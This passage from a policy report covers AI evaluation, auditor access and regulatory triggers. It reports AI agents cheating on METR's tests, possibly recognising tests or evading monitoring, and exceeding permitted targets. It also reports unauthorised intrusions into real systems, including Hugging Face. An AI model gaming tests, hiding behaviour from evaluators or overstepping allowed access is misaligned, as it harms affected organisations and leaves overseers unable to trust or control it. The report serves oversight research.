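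METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's rate of zero in OpenAI's own test could therefore mean that it was trained better or that it is better at recognizing tests.

### From test scores to harm

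By 2025, language models did well on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help beginners make biological weapons. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

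These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is good evidence that the models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, however well the models scored on written tests. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

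The trial can't settle what later models can do. Its participants used models that are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist. Such trials take months to prepare, run and analyse, and developers have usually released stronger models by then. The trial also doesn't cover trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer.

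Such trials should not replace benchmarks altogether, since nobody can run one for every model and every danger. Vanschoren suggests reserving the more rigorous and costly safety tests for models that are already highly capable or meant for high-risk uses. He adds that fixed tests can miss unforeseen kinds of harm, and that expert adversaries may get around them. He therefore wants people to keep attacking models deliberately and to monitor them after release.

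### What better access would fix

Some of these errors come from what outsiders can't see or use. Evaluators can elicit more of a model's ability if they have the developer's harness and a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They are more likely to notice cheating if they can read the model's full reasoning, and they can check whether it has seen the questions before if they can search its training data. Developers have all of this, so they know more than outsiders on these points.

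Other problems affect developers as much as outsiders. OpenAI can't use ExploitBench to measure improvement beyond 100%, and its staff discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified only after the whole industry had been using it. A company also can't see the effects of a model it hasn't released.

Developers have some advantage over outsiders in detecting evaluation awareness. They can watch how a model behaves when their own staff use it and compare that behaviour with its test results, while METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. But developers still have to interpret the same ambiguous behaviour, and their monitors may miss the same things.

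Even very good access leaves a lot of doubt. In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and saw a large amount of confidential evidence. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

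### What imperfect tests can still do

Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of this, because a flawed test may still rank models correctly if many of its flaws affect every model. If 16% of the problems in a benchmark are faulty, all the scores are too low, but a model that is much better at programming will still usually score higher. METR says that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a comparison of two models' time horizons is somewhat more precise than either estimate alone.

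Long trends are also more reliable than single measurements. According to one reply to the LessWrong essay, current estimates are noisy and easy to game, but time horizons have grown exponentially for six years and other data show similar trends. No plausible error in a few tasks could explain an increase from seconds to hours. The trend is good evidence that models have improved, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to decide soon about a single model.

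The ranking argument fails when models are close together or when an error affects one of them much more than the others. METR sees little point in caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 20% above the previous best. But the treatment of cheating determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above or below Claude Opus 4.6. Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, slightly below Opus's 12 hours, but about six times as long if METR leaves out the cheating attempts.

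Tests are most useful when they reveal a dangerous ability, because a genuine success is hard to dispute. OpenAI used its test results to place GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity and strengthened its safeguards. To do so, it needed to know that the model had reached that level, but not how far above it the model was. A company or regulator that wants to relax its precautions needs more evidence, because a model's failures on tests are only weak evidence of safety until serious attempts to elicit the ability have also failed.

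## What outside evaluators and regulators are able to see

Developers can switch off a model's safeguards, read its full reasoning and search its training data. Outsiders can do these things only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to give them access. When an outside evaluator reports that a model seems safe, readers therefore need to know what the evaluator could access.

### Levels of access

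*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a few internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would change the output. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. When the paper was published, auditors of the leading models had mostly had black-box access.

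Two years later, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often still couldn't examine a model's internals, although some had begun to receive its written reasoning.

The table divides access more finely, because an evaluator may get reasoning traces without the weights, or interview staff without running a single test.

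| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | What can a customer get the released model to do? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Can the model do a dangerous task if it doesn't refuse? | Why it failed when it failed |
| Reasoning traces and fine-tuning | Did the model refuse, cheat or hold back? Does a little extra training bring out the ability? | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
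| Weights and internals | Do stronger attacks work? Does the model recognise a test without writing so? | How the company trained the model and uses it |
| Company documents, logs and staff | Has the model misbehaved inside the company? Did the company follow its own rules? | Anything nobody noticed or recorded |

Public queries are sometimes enough to find a serious fault. In 2025, the US government's CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Early access had helped the team understand the system, but the team attacked the released version. A failed attack on a public product proves much less than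 a successful one, because filters may have hidden the model's ability and limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for reliable statistics.

An evaluator can measure a model's ability more directly with refusals and filters switched off. Reasoning traces help explain why the model fails. If fine-tuning the model with a short round of extra training brings out an ability that no prompt did, anyone who stole the weights could bring it out too.

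Evaluators need far fewer runs if they can see a model's token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 1,500 of them to measure that rate to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence, while one who can see the probabilities needs only one request.

Outside evaluators can learn things from company records that they can't learn by testing the model. For its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR (2025) received internal documents and written replies to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Records are also the only good way to check a declared compute figure, since even the weights don't show how long the developer trained the model. An outside tester could therefore know a lot about what a model can do without knowing whether it exceeds a compute threshold.

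*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives direct evidence about the system, and the paper argues that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is hard to accept now that models sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently during them. The paper also observes, more convincingly, that greater access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is a large part of why companies resist granting it.

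The EU's code of practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a concrete level for each:

- black-box access and minimal information, for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk;
- grey-box access and substantial information, for a large jump in capability;
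- white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change, or when the decision to release depends on the results.

This would give "appropriate" some specific meaning, but it is the researchers' interpretation. The code does not specify when a developer must go beyond the lowest level.

### What limits an evaluator's independence

Deep access is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to use it or can't publish the results.

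Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR usually needs one to two weeks for its standard process alone. Some evaluators get more than 20 business days, which lets them design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the testing period short, since a longer one can delay a release.

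An evaluator's computing budget limits how many runs it can do, and strong models are expensive to test. Running GPT-6 Astra through ARC Prize's games once at maximum effort cost at least $17,000. A developer that supplies the computing credits also influences how thorough the test can be. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps evaluators use a given budget more efficiently by continuing tests where the results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

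Evaluators' rights to publish their findings vary widely. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

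Outside reviewers sometimes publish critical findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR criticised the sample size and questions of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. This example doesn't show how many critical reports have stayed private.

When a company withholds evidence, a statement about the redactions can help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR has seen the redacted text and has less reason than the companies to play it down.

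Legal protection matters most to testers who have no agreement with the developer. A company's terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so independent researchers who try can lose their account or face a lawsuit. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they give access to after a model's release, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing personal data.

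Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees think they could be fired for speaking candidly.

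METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts access and computing credits from them. It can afford to forgo payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as it announced in August 2026. Few other evaluators have comparable funding.

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture also seems to fail Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that these criteria require independence from the developer, and lists shareholdings and funding as examples of disqualifying ties.

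An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access, so one that wants to evaluate the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

### Three evaluations compared

Three evaluations from 2026 used different kinds of access and could answer different questions.

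| Evaluation | Access | Conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Queries, including without safeguards; raw reasoning; the company's answers to a questionnaire | Not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research | Couldn't check whether the model had learned to evade monitoring |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September | Queries with filters against cyber misuse switched off | More unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models | All in simulation |
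| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident, August | Internal records and six days on site | The agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored | Too much material for people to read |

METR had good access to Sol by the standards of pre-release testing. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and a guide to setting up its own harness. METR concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because cheating had made its main measurement unreliable, METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so this conclusion is less independent than it looks.

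In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Astra never went beyond its permitted target and Sol often did. The tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct. AISI's rates count completed attacks, and a more skilled model will complete more of them even if it tries no more often. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have concluded that Astra was the better behaved of the two models, which is a strong argument for outside testing.

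During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, investigated the incident in August. They could study what the agents had written to one another, which querying the finished model would not have revealed.

The three investigators had little time to carry out their assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. To read everything in six days, each investigator would have had to get through about eight a minute. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and Greenblatt said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident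 or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, but these admissions come from the investigators themselves.

More time and a narrower question seem to help outside evaluators. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also revealed some.

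### Why developers restrict access

Developers worry about leaks, and Charnock and colleagues think some of these worries are reasonable. Token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design, including its size. A version that doesn't refuse harmful requests would help a criminal who got hold of it. Evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

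Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can handle most of these problems with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, a dedicated contact person and special rooms for reading documents. An interface can also let evaluators run some white-box methods without receiving the weights. Tools for keeping a company's secrets hidden during a deep inspection are less mature and probably still too inefficient to use reliably at scale.

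Developers gained another reason in the summer of 2026, when agents acted against real organisations during tests of hacking ability. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. It reported that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, or about 8%. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

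AISI had created much of the risk itself. According to Pinsent Masons, it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. Evaluators can hardly avoid switching off safeguards, since a test with them on may underestimate the model, but AISI chose to connect the test to the internet without clear limits. It has since changed the security of its tests and says that work remains.

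Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and it paused cybersecurity tests by outsiders. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 31 August that it was resuming them with new controls. During such a pause, the public can rely only on the company's own account of its models' cyber abilities, which are among those that worry governments most.

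These incidents justify strict containment, but they are a weaker reason to deny outsiders access, because the Hugging Face attack came from one of OpenAI's own tests.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies have since published terms.

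| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval; Anthropic can make narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
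| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One large reinforcement-learning run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results; selected models and staff | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
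| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise, at least to METR. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Earlier in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and much more limited. Even METR presumably can't use the simple formula to check Anthropic's compute figures, because it isn't allowed to see the architecture, which determines the number of active parameters. METR could use chip records instead, if it can see them.

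OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, describes pilot projects with four organisations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

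Six evaluators from Apollo Research have four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the evaluators can see relevant code, the results and rewards of reinforcement-learning runs, and reasoning traces, and can query versions of models saved during training. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering.

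Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can say so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential. The right is valuable because a report that lists what the evaluators couldn't see is much harder to mistake for an assurance that nothing is wrong.

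By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke of Apollo accused OpenAI of reducing the whole evaluation to the reinforcement learning part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said this access covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and that Apollo can ask for more.

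Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly what is in dispute. If Meinke is right, though, Apollo doesn't have the access it needs. It is supposed to assess whether models have tried to subvert control during internal use, and it can't determine that from records of one training stage. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

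thezvi finds a further gap: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. A regulator might care about that more than about any single test result, and it takes documents and free conversations with staff to find out.

### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has let the European Commission demand a developer's technical documentation, and any other information it needs to check compliance, without the developer's consent. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer to discuss what it needs.

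Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do this when the documents leave doubt about whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access to the model, including the source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

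On paper, these powers cover every level of access in the first table. The Act doesn't name weights or activations, but "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad enough to include them. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches. METR can't impose a comparable penalty on a company that fills in a questionnaire carelessly.

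The Commission started with the milder power, sending its first binding requests for information in August. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Written answers can establish whether a company has a policy or knew about a problem, but they can't reveal an ability that the company itself has missed. To find one, the AI Office would have to use Article 92.

The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they also work on research funding and the adoption of AI, so only some of them supervise general-purpose models. METR assigned six people to Anthropic alone. Assigning six to each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations would take 72 people, more than half of the Office. The 60 scientists on the panel can advise and raise alerts, and the Commission can hire some of them for an evaluation, but they are not permanent inspectors.

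The public also learns less from compelled access than the powers suggest, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A developer's answers may lead to a fine or a change in the model without the details becoming public.

Britain and the United States still rely mainly on companies' consent. OpenAI's agreements with AISI and CAISI are voluntary, so a company that disliked a result could decline the next test. American authorities can force companies to hand over evidence when they investigate or sue. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. Such cases can uncover internal documents that evaluators wouldn't get by asking, but usually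 only after something has gone wrong.

### Duties to bring in outsiders

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice asks signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

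The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and the same ones appear repeatedly. METR, for example, appears in Anthropic's programme, in OpenAI's and in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A developer that uses the exception must still account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets the Act's duty to evaluate its model.

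Illinois will be the first of the three American states with frontier laws to require independent audits, every year from January 2028. Unlike a capability test, an audit checks whether a company followed its published safety framework. A company can therefore pass even if the framework is weak or its own tests missed something dangerous. But OpenAI's four pilot projects don't check compliance at all, and an annual requirement means that a company can't simply stop inviting outsiders in.

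Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and California lawmakers have proposed two bills to address this gap. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could cite its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers could, however, shop around for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report misconduct.

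At the federal level, the only arrangement is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess safety practices. Nobody can enforce the pledge in court, and companies still negotiate evaluators' access themselves. OpenAI says its four pilot projects support its commitments under the accord. That may well be correct, but the projects fall far short of what Altman promised two weeks before signing the accord.

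## What can trigger regulation when capabilities are uncertain

Tests can't establish the limits of what a model can do, and outsiders often see only what its developer agrees to show them. A law still has to settle whose models get examined in the first place. Supporters of compute thresholds can turn this difficulty into an argument for their policy:

1. Duties should be heavier where the risk is greater.
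2. Risk depends on what a model can do.
3. Outsiders can't measure that reliably, and nobody can measure it before training.
4. So the first trigger for regulation should be something outsiders can check early.

### How well the argument holds up

Much of the point of regulating frontier models is to find out how large their risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this arguably the chief task of such a law for now. Few people would dispute that duties should depend on risk once it is known, but a duty to test a model therefore has to apply when risk is only suspected. Heim and Koessler likewise say that governments currently regulate large models because they might be dangerous, not because anyone is sure they are.

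Capability is also only part of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Together they could create a risk that neither creates alone, and a law that classifies models one at a time would not account for that risk.

The claim about measurement is strongest before training, when there is no model to test. After training, a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can seldom show that the model lacks one, and a developer would have to show this to escape regulation.

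Even if all three premises hold, they don't single out compute. The trigger has to be something regulators can track, and it also has to be related to danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute met both conditions for several years. Training larger models took scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track, and scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. A company's research spending also meets both conditions to some extent. "Outsiders" here has to mean regulators who can demand records, because the public has only rough estimates.

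Compute can be measured, but it may be the wrong quantity to use, and an exact count of operations could give officials false confidence and direct their attention to the wrong models. Heim and Koessler reply that a trigger for scrutiny needs less accuracy than a ban. They would use crude measures to trigger only light, provisional duties, and require better measures for burdensome or lasting ones. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users assess their systemic risks, although risk doesn't suddenly rise at that number.

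This is a good defence of examining some harmless models. It doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, so alternatives to compute are worth considering.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a measured level of dangerous ability that triggers duties or safeguards. For example, a company might decide to strengthen its security before it trains a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on such thresholds for their most important decisions. These thresholds apply to the ability itself, so a developer can't avoid them by training more efficiently or copying a larger model.

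The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks each law addresses. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific method for the EU in a study for the Joint Research Centre. An authority would combine a model's results on several benchmarks into a weighted score and compare it with a reference model's score. The authority would update the method every six months and take precautions against companies deliberately lowering their models' scores.

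Comparison with a reference model suits the AI Act's strictest class, but it is less useful for finding a single dangerous skill, because an average score can hide one. Someone also has to choose the pass mark. Burden and colleagues propose using tests of four broad mental abilities to decide which models are general-purpose, but they leave the choice of pass mark to policymakers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. This would be especially harmful now, when the public depends on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about their models. The incentive is weaker if companies have to test their models anyway, but then a different trigger has to require the testing. A capability threshold therefore works better as a second step than as a first one. Ball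 and Ramakrishnan would still consider special requirements for developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits harm directly by stating how likely and how severe an outcome may be. In Britain's nuclear industry, for example, the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds partly because a single scale can cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps companies allocate safety spending consistently. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

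A made-up case shows how much such a threshold would demand of evaluators. Suppose a government tolerates ten expected deaths a year from a model's help with one kind of attack. Each successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and five groups attempt one each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

10 / (10,000 × 5) = 0.0002,

or 0.02 percentage points. The laboratory trial with 153 novices left an uncertainty of several percentage points in either direction, and it covered only some of the steps an attacker would need.

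The number of groups would have to come from intelligence agencies. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold this kind of information while companies know what their models can do, so neither has everything it needs for an estimate. Companies also have a reason to produce low figures, and a regulator might have to make its own estimates to check them. Other industries don't agree on how much risk is acceptable either. The yearly probability they tolerate for accidents that kill 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

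Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or government would decide how much harm is acceptable, identify the ways a model could contribute to that harm, and work out the capability level at which the harm would exceed the limit. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would treat the result as one consideration among several.

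### Regulating the company

Under entity-based regulation, features of a company determine whether the rules apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that the amount is only an illustration, and that a law could count spending on compute alone.

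Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks themselves because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. An AI developer might leave a powerful training method open to theft, fail to vet new employees, or run hundreds of small models together as one strong system. A threshold for individual models can miss all of these.

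Supervising companies rather than individual models also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, such as whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed its own training-data summary. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer would regularly report on major new abilities in anything it trains, stores or runs.

Regulation could apply to companies whose research spending exceeds a threshold. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, and auditors can examine its accounts. Unlike a revenue threshold, a spending threshold would also cover a laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Auditors would still have to decide which spending counts at a company like Google, which does many kinds of research. A developer could also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies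 as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is weakest against small, efficient developers. On Clark's assumptions, renting the chips for the estimated 4.1 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek's R1 would cost about $2.8 million. Staff and experiments cost much more, but a company could plausibly build such a model on far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and that they have no very good answer to this. They would still want closer supervision of the leaders, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

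Another company-level proposal, described by Lawfare, is a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind its members. It would have a government supervisor, with appeals to the federal courts. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, so the law would still need a test for who is a frontier developer.

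### Counting users

A model can also do harm because so many people use it. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The researchers worry about biases, such as a slight political slant or a tendency to repeat stereotypes, that hardly matter in one answer but could change what a society believes when repeated in millions. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think this harm is almost certainly happening already and that a model needn't be near the frontier to cause it.

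Under their method, every company that hosts a model for many users would report each month how many people sent it more than a set number of requests. The authority would add up the reports for each model. The researchers reject download counts and search statistics, which measure popularity but not use, and surveys, because people often don't know which model they are using. They expect companies to start reporting at thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach might count towards its classification only once the model has millions of users.

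User numbers are available only after release, too late to protect a model during training or to stop a developer from publishing its parameters. They would also miss a model with only ten users, even if all ten were using it to build weapons. Röttger and colleagues argue that their method is practical, but leave open whether the EU should adopt it. They also note that some duties in the strictest class, such as protecting a model's parameters, have little to do with bias. User numbers would make more sense as a trigger for separate duties, such as testing for political slant.

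### Rules on inference compute

Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK threshold regimes he reviews place no duties on inference. A law could fill this gap by regulating models that use more than a certain amount of compute to run.

A limit on a model's total inference would mostly measure its popularity. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so 10^25 operations would let it process

10^25 / (2 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 tokens.

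If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the model would reach that total in about four and a half months, even if they asked only everyday questions. A limit on compute per task would come closer to addressing the real concern that using a lot of compute on one task can make a modest model much more capable. But users could split a task between accounts, and someone would have to define where one task ends and the next begins.

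Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. This is encouraging if the company running the model cooperates, but he rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it. Cloud companies could check their customers, but this is harder for inference than for training. Few customers rent chips for a large training run, and they are easy to identify, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Inspecting those requests also intrudes much more on privacy. Inference compute is therefore a better basis for duties on cloud companies and other hosts than for deciding which developers to regulate.

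### Combining triggers

A law can apply only when a model meets both of two triggers, or when it meets either one. Suppose each trigger catches 10 of 14 dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both would catch about 7 on average, and accepting either would catch about 13. Accepting either would also cover more harmless models. The gain from accepting either is smaller when both triggers miss the same models. Compute and research spending, for example, would both miss a dangerous model that was cheap and efficient to develop. California imposes its heaviest duties only when compute and revenue are both high, which spares smaller companies but leaves more gaps in coverage.

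Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed design, which they consider a possible intermediate step, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under supervision. The regulator could then examine security and internal use while keeping a familiar test, though that test would have the usual weaknesses of compute thresholds.

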